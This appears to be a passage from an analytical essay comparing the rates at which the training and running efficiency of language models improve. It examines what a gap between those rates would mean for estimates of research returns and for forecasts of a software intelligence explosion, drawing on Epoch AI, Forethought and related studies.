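The gain from the first step looks large because most of it was already available. The developer could have halved the running cost without any new algorithm by spending 30% more on training. After that, each doubling of training efficiency adds less runtime efficiency. The whole process provides at most 2.7 doublings of runtime efficiency, compared with roughly 20 in Forethought's model of an explosion.

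Advances that make parameters more efficient still reduce running costs directly, in addition to these gains. If e is the number of runtime doublings that overtraining buys per training doubling, then, leaving out advances that help only running,

rate ratio = g_N / (g_N + g_D) + e

where g_N and g_D are the growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. If the two grow equally fast, the rate ratio without conversion is 0.5. In the second step of the table, e is also 0.5, which brings the ratio up to 1. The substitution would then be exactly right, but only while training efficiency improved fourfold. At Epoch AI's growth rate for language models, about 1.1 a year, that takes around 15 months. In the next step, the ratio falls below 0.7, and it continues towards 0.5.

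Converting training gains into runtime gains can therefore make past rates of training and runtime progress look more alike than future rates will be. Runtime efficiency would improve quickly while developers moved from compute-optimal models to heavily overtrained ones, but they can't repeat that gain. They have already used most of the available range in models like Gemma 7B.

Converting a training gain into a runtime gain also uses up the training gain. Suppose that better data make training four times as efficient. A developer with a compute-optimal model can use the whole gain to overtrain a smaller model of the same quality, and the same chips could then run about 3.7 times as many copies. Or the developer can train a better compute-optimal model. By the Chinchilla rule, that model would have twice as many parameters and take twice as much compute per token, so the same chips could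 run half as many copies as before.

Eth and Davidson write in a footnote that a gain in training efficiency can go towards a faster model or a more capable one, but that an analyst can't count the entire gain towards both. They therefore don't add the rates of efficiency and capability progress together.

The same restriction applies to their estimate of *r*. If they justify a runtime *r* of 1.4 by assuming that developers convert training gains into cheaper running, those gains are no longer available for larger training runs. Their further allowance for new capabilities would then have to be based on other improvements, such as better prompting or fine-tuning methods.

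## Have language models become cheaper to train and to run at the same rate?

Language models may have become cheaper to train and to run at about the same rate, but the available estimates don't establish this. The standard estimate is that training efficiency doubles about every 8 months. The most careful estimate for running efficiency, which is based on prices, is a doubling about every 7 months. However, the two estimates cover different years and use different tests. The uncertainty in the running estimate alone means that running efficiency could have improved at less than half the rate of training efficiency, or at almost twice the rate.

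### The 8-month estimate for training

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measure how well a model predicts the next token in Wikipedia articles or in the Penn Treebank, a collection of mostly newspaper text. Ho and colleagues fitted a loss formula to these results in which parameter efficiency and data efficiency each grow at a constant rate.

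In their preprint, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The abstract rounds this to 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14. In the conference version, they estimate 6.1 months from their preferred formula and 7.5 months from all their formulas pooled, with a wider 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months.

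They also tried a simpler method, looking for later models that matched an older one with less training compute. In the preprint, this gave 5.9 months for models at the level of GPT-2 and 14.9 months for models at the level of Megatron-LM, another 2019 model. They don't rely on this result because it depends so much on the chosen target.

The main method assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, has since written for Epoch AI that this is clearly false. Ho cites an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

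### What the same data imply about running

Since only parameter efficiency makes a model cheaper to run, the two separate rates in this fit also imply a rate ratio.

The coefficients in the preprint imply that data efficiency doubled every 9 months and parameter efficiency every 12 years. Taken literally, this means parameter efficiency improved at 0.06 times the rate of data efficiency. In the conference version, parameter efficiency didn't improve at all, and Ho and colleagues left it out of their table of what drove progress because its contribution was almost always 0%.

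These numbers are rough. In the preprint, the 95% interval for progress in parameter efficiency runs from a steady decline to roughly one doubling every year and a half. With total training progress held at its central value, the upper end would mean a rate ratio of just under 0.5. The fit gives a much more precise estimate of the sum of the parameter and data rates than of either rate alone. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on random resamples of their dataset, a higher parameter rate nearly always came with a lower data rate. Ho adds in the Epoch AI article that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes led the fit to attribute most of the gain to parameters instead of data.

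The fit also leaves out advances that improve only runtime efficiency, such as quantization. The 8-month estimate is therefore very weak evidence of how fast runtime efficiency improved, even though it comes from data on model size.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

At the doubling rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, training efficiency would have risen about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to look for the advances that produced this increase.

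The researchers started with a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. They also compared the Transformer with an LSTM, the standard design for language models before it. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, but the measured advantage was only 7.9-fold because the improvements partly overlap. Adding estimates from the literature for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways to divide text into tokens brings the total to about 76-fold, which still leaves a gap of about 290-fold.

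Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, the extrapolated advantage is 352-fold. Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on balancing model size and data to that of Hoffmann and colleagues also matters more at scale. It adds a factor of 3.7, and all other changes together add a factor of only 2.6.

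The total gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, which means doubling every 11 months. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this gain in logarithmic terms. The remaining factor of 2.6, which doesn't depend on scale, amounts to one doubling every eight years.

As Epoch AI points out, the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the factor of 352 depends on extrapolating a trend over about five more orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data quality and did not study improvements made after pre-training. But if they are even roughly right, the 8-month figure partly reflects growth in compute. A developer who had trained only small models, with 10^16 FLOP each, would have seen a gain of perhaps 20-fold in a decade, a doubling time of more than two years.

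The measured growth in efficiency also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with more compute each year. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about twice that of ordinary dense Transformers.

One of the two large changes, training smaller models on more data, reduced the compute needed to run models more than the compute needed to train them. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters but trained on only 1.44 tokens per parameter, close to what Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. The refitted loss formula from the previous section implies that a compute-optimal model with the same loss would have about 116 billion parameters and train on 2.1 trillion tokens. It would take 1.7 times less compute to train and 4.6 times less to run. Developers could make this correction only once, and an estimate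 based on training compute would miss most of the savings in runtime compute.

### Better data and newer estimates

Most of the more recent estimates of training progress are faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted a trend line to models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. Their training efficiency rose 16- to 60-fold a year, doubling every 2 to 3 months. Unlike the figure from Ho and colleagues, this estimate includes improvements made after pre-training.

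Epoch AI lists several other estimates for roughly the same years, with central values from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. Its own best guess, counting all training compute, is 10-fold a year (80% interval 2- to 50-fold), which is a doubling time of 3.6 months (2.1 to 12). It describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy". One of its examples implies a 240-million-fold annual gain, because GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took around a fifth of the training compute.

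A rate of 10-fold a year also seems too fast for the changes in model design that researchers know about. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate their efficiency should differ by a factor of about a million, yet their designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI thinks that better data explain much of the difference, especially synthetic data written by other models. It notes that models continued to improve during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than efficiency gains that appear only at larger scale.

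Gains from data can be very uneven between training and running. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, a small model from 2019 that learned from the larger BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% of the training compute, but it still had 60% of the parameters. Training became 33 times cheaper and running only about 1.7 times cheaper, for a rate ratio of 0.15. (The 3% doesn't include the compute that went into BERT itself.)

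### What prices measure

Developers of leading models rarely publish how many parameters their models have or how much compute each answer takes. They do publish prices, usually per million tokens, so most studies of running costs start with those prices.

Besides cheaper chips and better software, smaller profit margins can also lower prices. The three effects multiply:

fall in price = gain from chips × gain from lower margins × gain from software

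Epoch AI published the best-known price study, by Ben Cottier and colleagues, in 2025. It tracks the lowest price per token of any model that matches or beats a well-known model's score on one of six tests. That price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 a year.

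The fastest rates come from very short periods. According to the study's price list, the 900-fold annual rate for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond is based on four models that appeared within seven months in 2024. The price fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens, and the study used a trend line to convert that drop into an annual rate. Epoch AI warns that the fastest declines are recent and may not last.

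Nine of the study's 21 price series also end with the same model, Microsoft's Phi 4. Epoch AI later cited the Phi series, in an article on software progress, as an example of what synthetic data can do. Much of the measured fall in price therefore depends on one small model whose developers relied on larger models.

These prices include all three factors, and they are prices per token, not per completed task.

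Studies that don't hold performance fixed find much slower rates. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) grouped models by market segment and found that prices halved every 13 months for the cheapest models and every 19 months for mid-priced ones, with no clear trend for flagship models. The models in each segment also improved over this time, so these rates understate the gain in efficiency.

### Separating software from chips and margins

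In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring runtime efficiency from prices. They recovered token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests to get the price of completing a whole test. For GPQA Diamond, they had 138 prices for 93 models.

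They then estimated how fast the price fell for models with the same score. Their main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For these, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on AIME, a test based on a mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, it fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, but with only 13 data points, the interval around that estimate includes no fall.

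To remove the effect of profit margins, they repeated the estimate with open-weight models, which any company can download and offer to customers. Competition should keep the price of these models close to the cost of running them. To remove the effect of chips, they assumed that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year, and divided by 1.43. The table gives the resulting split. The effect of margins is the rate for all models divided by the rate for open-weight ones.

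| Test | Total fall in price per year | From margins | From chips | From software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 1.15× | 1.43× | 3.2× |
| AIME | 11.7× | 2.5× | 1.43× | 3.3× |

The overall reductions differ by a factor of two, but the software gains are almost the same. On GPQA Diamond, the estimated software gain is 3.22-fold a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75), which is a doubling time of 7.1 months (4.4 to 19). On AIME, the doubling time is 7.0 months (4.0 to 27).

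The adjustment for chips may be slightly too large. According to the title of its source, performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year. That cuts costs by only 23%, so the divisor would be 1.3, which gives a 3.5-fold software gain and a doubling time of 6.6 months.

The adjustment for margins is harder to check. Companies that host open models may also have cut their margins as competition grew, which the method would count as better software. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, an earlier analysis of the same kind of data, still suggests that open models are the better guide. Their prices fell more slowly and more evenly across levels of quality, while prices in general changed abruptly around May 2024, possibly because cheap open models had forced other sellers to lower their prices.

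The choice of models matters much more than either adjustment. Across all open models, including those that an earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the software gain on GPQA Diamond is 0.85-fold a year (90% interval 0.43 to 1.70), meaning that efficiency got slightly worse. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues argue that developers of the excluded models were optimising for something else, such as speed or other abilities. That is reasonable, but the selection also makes the trend steeper, because it keeps an expensive early model that had few rivals and drops an equally expensive later model with the same score.

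The rate of price decline also varies with performance. Among all models, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond and 1.7-fold for the lowest. A single figure of 3-fold a year averages very different rates, as the range of 9- to 900-fold in Epoch AI's study also suggests.

Meanwhile, the price of running the best-performing model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because record-holding models became larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a fixed price improved only about half as fast as they did with no limit on price. A given level of performance still became cheaper over time, but the newest abilities usually start out expensive.

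### Measures that don't use prices

A more direct method is to count the parameters a model needs for a given score, since running compute per token is proportional to active parameters. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, did this for 29 openly available base models, which are models before fine-tuning. They define a model's capability density as

density = parameters that a reference model would need for the same score / parameters the model actually has

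"Densing Law of LLMs" uses small reference models, with up to 0.8 billion parameters, to estimate the score a reference model of any size would get after training on one trillion tokens. If a 2-billion-parameter model scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model would, its density is 3.

On five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the highest density of any model so far doubled every 3.3 months, which is about 12-fold growth a year. This is more than twice the growth rate from adjusted prices, and calculating it requires no assumptions about chips or margins. As an example of rising density, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral-7B, matched it with 35% of the parameters.

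But overtraining also raises density, even if the algorithms stay the same. By the refitted loss formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 23-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion. The smaller model's density is therefore 2.9 instead of 1, an increase that would take about five months at the rate Xiao and colleagues found. Density also doesn't account for the number of tokens a model generates.

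The gain also depends on the task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models, released from September 2023 to June 2026, on factual knowledge. Larger models were more accurate, but newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, as a later estimate suggests for reasoning tests, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. It rose by a tenth of that, a trend statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newer models apparently need fewer parameters to reason, but not to store facts. A rate measured on one kind of test may therefore not apply to another, although research mostly needs reasoning, and an AI researcher can look facts up.

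*The Price of Progress* compares its price-based estimate of a 3-fold gain a year with an experimental study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025, excluding the effect of better hardware. But a 3.1-fold gain over two years is only about 1.8-fold a year. The doubling time would then be about 15 months, twice as long as the one estimated from prices.

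### The two sides compared

The table converts the main estimates to doubling times. Of the estimates for running models, only those from *The Price of Progress* and the energy study exclude the effect of better chips and measure more than parameter count.

| Source | Level of performance | Years | Doubling time (months) | Interval (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Training** | | | | |
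| Ho and colleagues, preprint | Predicting text | 2012–2023 | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, conference version | Predicting text | 2012–2023 | 7.5 | 2 to 22 (90%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, experiments | Predicting text | 2012–2023 | 11 | Not given |
| MIRI | General capability | 2023–2025 | 2 to 3 | 1.6 to 12 (80%) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | General capability | Around 2025 | 3.6 | 2.1 to 12 (80%) |
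| **Running** | | | | |
| Epoch AI, unadjusted prices | Six tests | 2021–2025 | 1.2 to 3.8 | Not given |
| *The Price of Progress*, software only | GPQA Diamond | 2024–2025 | 7.1 | 4.4 to 19 (90%) |
| *The Price of Progress*, software only | AIME | 2024–2025 | 7.0 | 4.0 to 27 (90%) |
| Xiao and colleagues, parameters | Five tests | 2023–2024 | 3.3 | Not given |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues, energy | Not specified | 2023–2025 | About 15 | Not given |
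| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, parameters | Factual knowledge | 2023–2026 | No clear gain | Not given |

If training efficiency doubles every 8.4 months and runtime efficiency every 7.1, runtime efficiency improves 1.2 times as fast, so training figures would slightly understate progress in running models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists these two estimates with a third, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. The three doubling times are 8, 7½ and 6 months, which seem to agree closely.

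The uncertainty intervals make this comparison much weaker. Even if the training figure of 8.4 months were exactly right, the interval for running models on GPQA Diamond would allow the ratio between the two rates to be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.9. Uncertainty about the training figure widens that range further. Tadepalli found that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

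The two central figures also cover separate periods, since the training data end in 2023 and the price data begin in April 2024. A more recent training estimate would match the price data better. The rate ratio falls to 0.5 with Epoch AI's best guess of 3.6 months for training, and to between 0.3 and 0.4 with MIRI's estimate. On these figures, training efficiency has recently improved two to three times as fast as runtime efficiency.

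That result isn't firm either. If runtime efficiency is measured by density instead, Epoch AI's training estimate gives a rate ratio of 1.1. The adjusted prices are more relevant to automated research because they reflect all the tokens a model needs to finish a test, whereas density accounts only for parameters. But the prices come from a small set of open models over 19 months. The recent training estimates may also overstate how fast training efficiency is improving, since they usually leave out the compute used to train a larger model that wrote the training data.

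The tests also differ. Ho and colleagues measured training gains by how well models predict ordinary text, which improves smoothly as models get better. The main evidence on the cost of running models comes from science questions and competition mathematics. Developers have worked hard to improve scores on such tests, partly with fine-tuning and long reasoning, which the training estimate excludes. The price data also reflect software that makes models cheaper to run but not to train. The two studies therefore cover different sets of advances, and their methods give no reason to expect the same result.

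Some of the fall in prices also comes from overtraining and distillation rather than better algorithms, and these can lower prices further only within the limits described in the previous section. Their share of the 3-fold yearly gain is unknown, because *The Price of Progress* counts distillation and better training data as algorithmic progress.

Eth and Davidson averaged two conflicting estimates of the doubling time for progress in language models, 8 months and 4 months, to get 6 months, which happens to be close to the 7 months from adjusted prices. Averaging is sensible when two figures are uncertain measurements of the same rate, but a single average can't show whether training and running improve at the same rate. To estimate the ratio between the two rates, researchers would need to follow one set of models over the same years and record how much compute each model used in training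 and how much it used to complete the same tasks.

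## What happens to forecasts of an intelligence explosion if the rates differ?

Most published estimates of *r* are only a little above 1, so even a small gap between the two rates could change the forecast. Runtime *r* equals training *r* multiplied by the rate ratio. The table applies this formula to four values from the literature. The last column gives the rate ratio at which runtime *r* would equal 1 (1 divided by training *r*).

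| Estimate | Training *r* | Runtime *r* at a ratio of 1 | At 0.75 | At 0.5 | Break-even ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forethought, all software | 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Epoch AI, computer vision | 1.26 | 1.26 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer vision | 1.4 | 1.40 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Epoch AI, language models | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.42 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

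The top row is only an illustration. Forethought started from a training estimate of 1.4 and adjusted it for several other factors, including new capabilities, so its 1.2 isn't a measure of training alone.

Two of the four estimates still imply an explosion at a ratio of 0.75, but none does at 0.5. The data for language models are consistent with ratios from about 0.4 to 1.9, and multiplying 1.89 by ratios in that range gives values from 0.76 to 3.6.

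### What crossing the threshold changes

Each doubling of efficiency takes 82% as long as the one before if *r* is 1.4, and 135% as long if *r* is 0.7. If the first doubling takes a month in both cases, the ten doublings needed to make AI about a thousand times as efficient take 4.8 months at 1.4 and almost four and a half years at 0.7.

The contrast is weaker if extra researchers add less to the pace of research. Forethought assumes that doubling AI labour speeds up research by only 23%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and because progress also depends on experiments. If *r* is 1.4, each doubling then takes 94% as long as the last, and ten doublings take 8 months. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 109% as long as the last, and ten take 15 months. On that assumption, the first few months would look much the same whether *r* was above or below the threshold.

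The rate ratio also affects how long an acceleration lasts. In Forethought's model, *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero when software can't improve further. Progress accelerates until *r* drops to 1, which happens after a fraction 1 − 1/*r*₀ of the possible doublings, where *r*₀ is the starting value. That fraction is 29% if *r* starts at 1.4, but only 5% if it starts at 1.05, its value at a rate ratio of 0.75.

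Forecasts also use training figures to set the starting speed of software progress. Forethought assumes that software had been doubling every 3 months before full automation. It began with a doubling time of 8 or 9 months for training efficiency, then shortened it to 6 months to include improvements made after training and to 3 months to include new capabilities. If runtime efficiency had grown half as fast as training efficiency, a forecast based on runtime efficiency alone should start from 12 months instead of 6. In Forethought's model, halving the initial speed makes the explosion take twice as long.

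### Pairing 9 months with 15

Eth and Davidson base their *r* of 1.4 on Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every 9 months. But their evidence that training and runtime efficiency improve at similar rates comes from OpenAI's doubling times, which are 16 months for training and 15 for running. If we combine Epoch AI's 9 months for training with OpenAI's 15 for running, runtime efficiency improves only 0.6 times as fast as training efficiency, and its *r* is 0.84. Each doubling would then take 14% longer than the last. Multiplying the range for training *r*, 0.8 to 2.4, by 0.6 gives 0.5 to 1.4. Part of that range is above 1, so an explosion would still be possible.

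These two figures aren't directly comparable, because Epoch AI's covers many levels of accuracy from 2012 to 2022, while OpenAI's runtime figure comes from comparing two networks at one easy accuracy target and stops in 2017.

But using OpenAI's figures for both gives 0.84 again. The training rate cancels out because a faster rate raises training *r* and lowers the rate ratio by the same factor. Only the runtime rate and the growth of research effort affect the result.

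Runtime *r* exceeds 1 only if runtime efficiency doubles in less than 12.6 months (1.4 × 9), which is roughly how long the number of vision researchers took to double. OpenAI's doubling time of 15 months is too slow. Its comparison at ResNet-50's accuracy is almost exactly at the threshold, at 13 months as published and about 12 when calculated from the exact operation counts. At higher accuracies, Tan and Le's published counts give doubling times of 7 to 14 months, most of which are fast enough. The figures cited by Eth and Davidson do imply a runtime *r* of 0.84, but these other results make it a weak estimate of runtime returns in vision.

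### Forethought's efficiency-only estimate

Forethought makes its own conversion from training efficiency to runtime efficiency in an appendix that leaves out gains in capability. It reasons that a fourfold gain in training efficiency brings a twofold to fourfold gain in runtime efficiency, a rate ratio of 0.5 to 1, and therefore lowers *r* from 1.4 to about 1. It then raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 to allow for techniques that make a finished model more efficient to run, such as distillation, pruning and quantization, and concludes that *r* is still fairly likely to exceed 1.

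The ratio of 0.5 comes from Eth and Davidson's footnote on the Chinchilla rule. The ratio can be lower, since better data and optimisers can improve training efficiency while doing little for runtime efficiency.

A larger problem is that the appendix leaves out three reductions that Forethought makes in its main estimate. There, it raises the 1.4 to 4 for new capabilities and improvements after training, and then lowers it in these steps:

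- From 4 to 3, because the compute available for experiments stops growing.
- From 3 to 1.7, because researchers no longer get larger hardware for which to invent new algorithms. The factor is 9/16, the ratio of Epoch AI's training doubling time to OpenAI's.
- From 1.7 to 1.2, because returns probably worsen before AI can do all the research.

Together, these steps cut the estimate by 70%. Cutting the efficiency-only range by the same percentage would lower it from 1–2 to 0.3–0.6. The reductions are rough guesses, but the reasons for them also apply to runtime efficiency. Forethought's main estimate therefore stays above 1 only if it includes the gains in capability.

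### Tadepalli's weighted average

Tadepalli replaces most of the substitution with a direct measurement of runtime efficiency. The runtime estimate for GPQA Diamond from *The Price of Progress* gets half the weight, and three training estimates, which cover about a decade and count compute directly, share the rest.

Tadepalli divides the resulting growth in efficiency, 0.92 a year, by growth in research staff at leading AI companies, 0.86 a year. This gives an *r* of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The table shows the *r* that each source would give alone.

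| Source | Efficiency growth per year | Weight | *r* from this source alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running language models, from prices | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training image-recognition models | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training language models, excluding gains that depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | | 1.07 |

Whether to count gains that depend on scale affects the answer most. The lowest estimate comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who attributed most progress since 2012 to changes that help more as training compute grows. Tadepalli excludes those changes and uses only the remaining 2.6-fold gain. Using the full gain, which Tadepalli gives as 6,930-fold, would raise that source's growth rate from 0.09 to about 0.80 and the combined *r* from 1.07 to 1.21. (The smaller total of 3,360-fold in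 the previous section gives almost the same result.) Dropping the source would raise the combined *r* to 1.26.

The low figure is worth keeping, even though it comes from experiments with very small models. The number of chips is fixed in a software intelligence explosion, so gains that depend on growing compute might stop.

The weights matter too, because the average is so close to 1. Weighting the four sources equally would lower *r* to 0.92. The average also counts the training estimates as if the rate ratio were 1. If the true ratio for those three sources were below about 0.82, the combined *r* would fall below 1 even with Tadepalli's weights.

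The published interval understates how much the sources disagree. Tadepalli averages the uncertainty within each source, which gives a 95% range for efficiency growth of 0.42 to 2.02 a year. One of the four inputs, 0.09, is far below that range. Drawing each simulated rate from a single source would widen the interval, but a rough calculation suggests it would hardly change the share of simulations in which *r* exceeds 1 (56% in the paper).

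The division also combines growth rates from different periods. The staff growth figures mostly cover late 2022 onwards, whereas two of the training estimates end in 2023 and the vision estimate ends in 2022. Erdil and colleagues get an *r* of 1.4 when they compare the vision series with the growth in vision researchers, but Tadepalli gets 1.07 by dividing it by recent staff growth.

An intelligence explosion in Tadepalli's model also requires capabilities to improve fast enough, but efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of simulations. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. At the central estimate, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion.

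### Three uses for the same chips

Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. A developer would also need chips for experiments and for training the next model. Many experiments are training runs, often small ones, so training efficiency directly affects how many the developer can run on its chips.

Suppose the developer keeps the same division of chips among the three uses, and research improves one efficiency more than the other.

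| Gain in efficiency | AI researchers | Experiments of a given kind | Time to train an equally good model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training 4×, running 2× | 2× | 4× | One-quarter |
| Training 2×, running 4× | 4× | 2× | One-half |

If training efficiency quadruples while runtime efficiency doubles, there are twice as many AI researchers, and each can run twice as many experiments as before. A forecast that used the training rate for the workforce would wrongly predict four times as many researchers. If runtime efficiency quadruples while training efficiency doubles, there are four times as many researchers, but each can run only half as many experiments as before.

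How much this matters depends on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Forethought weights the two inputs equally, with total research input proportional to √(researchers × experiments). Under this formula, total research input grows 2.8-fold in both rows, and a fast gain in one efficiency makes up for a slow gain in the other.

If each researcher instead needs a fixed number of experiments, the developer has to keep moving chips to whichever input is scarcer. Starting from an even split, research input grows 2.7-fold in both rows, almost the same as in Forethought's version. But after ten rounds, it has grown about 2,000-fold, compared with 33,000-fold in Forethought's version. Over time, the efficiency that improves more slowly limits the growth of research input. If runtime efficiency improves faster than training efficiency, a forecast should therefore use the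 training rate, because additional researchers would have too few experiments to run.

Analysts can easily double-count the benefit of running experiments with less compute. Training efficiency also reduced the compute that experiments needed during the years from which analysts estimate *r*, so past progress already includes some of that benefit. In Epoch AI's staff-and-compute estimate for language models, with a weight of two-thirds on compute, research effort grew at 1.15 a year and *r* was 0.96. Counting the experiments that the compute could support, instead of the compute itself, adds the 1.1 growth in training efficiency to the 1.3 growth in compute. Research effort then grows at about 1.88 a year, and *r* falls to 0.58.

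A forecast in which each experiment needs less and less compute should use the 0.58. Alternatively, it can use the 0.96 and hold experimental compute fixed, so that only labour grows, with a weight of one-third. Both methods predict that progress slows down if training and runtime efficiency grow at the same rate (a rate ratio of 1). For progress to speed up instead, runtime efficiency would have to grow about three times as fast as training efficiency. This result depends heavily on the weight given to compute.

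### The dispute over experiments

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. Below 1, a shortage of one input limits output no matter how much of the other is available. Above 1, either input can largely replace the other.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and human labour, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their estimate is 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they define the compute input as all research compute, but −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when they define it by experiments at the scale of the leading models. The second estimate is consistent with research needing compute and labour in fixed proportions. Automated researchers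 could make up for a shortage of compute if the first estimate is right, but would have to wait for experiments if the second is.

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* had already answered an earlier version of the objection, made by Epoch AI. Epoch AI used an elasticity of 0.7, taken from US manufacturing. Davidson calculates that at this elasticity, with equal weights on labour and compute, unlimited labour could speed up AI software progress only about sixfold. At an elasticity of 0.83, the limit is 32-fold.

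Davidson thinks the elasticity in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. Manufacturing studies cover only small changes in the ratio of labour to capital, and they measure the effect of more workers, whereas automated researchers could also become smarter and faster. Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments rather than compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a fixed level of capability. When the experiments are training runs, this argument depends on training efficiency.

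A skeptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. If each one has to use, say, 1% of a company's compute, better algorithms make the experiments more advanced but don't increase their number. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments, and also points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has therefore fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

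That history is good evidence against a strict limit on near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence that small experiments are enough, because researchers had more compute each year and could test ideas at larger scales. The results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small experiments may not be enough, because they could miss algorithms whose benefits appear mainly at large scale. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates don't settle the matter either, since one is above Davidson's range and the other is below it.

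AI researchers also expect experiments to be a constraint. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which overall estimates of how much abundant AI labour would speed up progress ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold. Five researchers considered a scenario in which each human researcher was replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. On average, they estimated that this 900-fold increase in labour would speed up progress only 5-fold.

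Eth and Davidson halve their best guess for *r*, from 1–4 to 0.5–2, to allow for fixed hardware. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming AI does all the research and people don't intervene. Davidson's post gives a probability of 10% to 40% for a more demanding outcome, a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware.

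### Training the next model

Some improvements take effect only after the developer trains a new model. If every training run took several months, the loop couldn't keep getting faster. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each gain in training efficiency to shorten the next run. For example, a developer with a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and use the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. If each later run takes 90% as long, any number fits into 20 months.

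Forethought tests this in a variant of its model in which training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles. In its typical accelerating case, the pace doubles after every five doublings of software. The variant uses one extra doubling to shorten training, so the pace doubles after every six. This changes the chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year by about one percentage point, and the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year by about two.

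The variant still measures software as a single quantity. With separate rates, five doublings of runtime efficiency come with five doublings of training efficiency if both improve equally fast, ten if runtime efficiency improves half as fast as training efficiency, and two and a half if it improves twice as fast. A developer who keeps model quality fixed needs only one doubling of training efficiency to halve the training time. Retraining would therefore prevent the expected acceleration only if runtime efficiency improved more than five times as fast as training efficiency. For a developer who also wants better models, that threshold would be lower, because those models use up part of the training gain.

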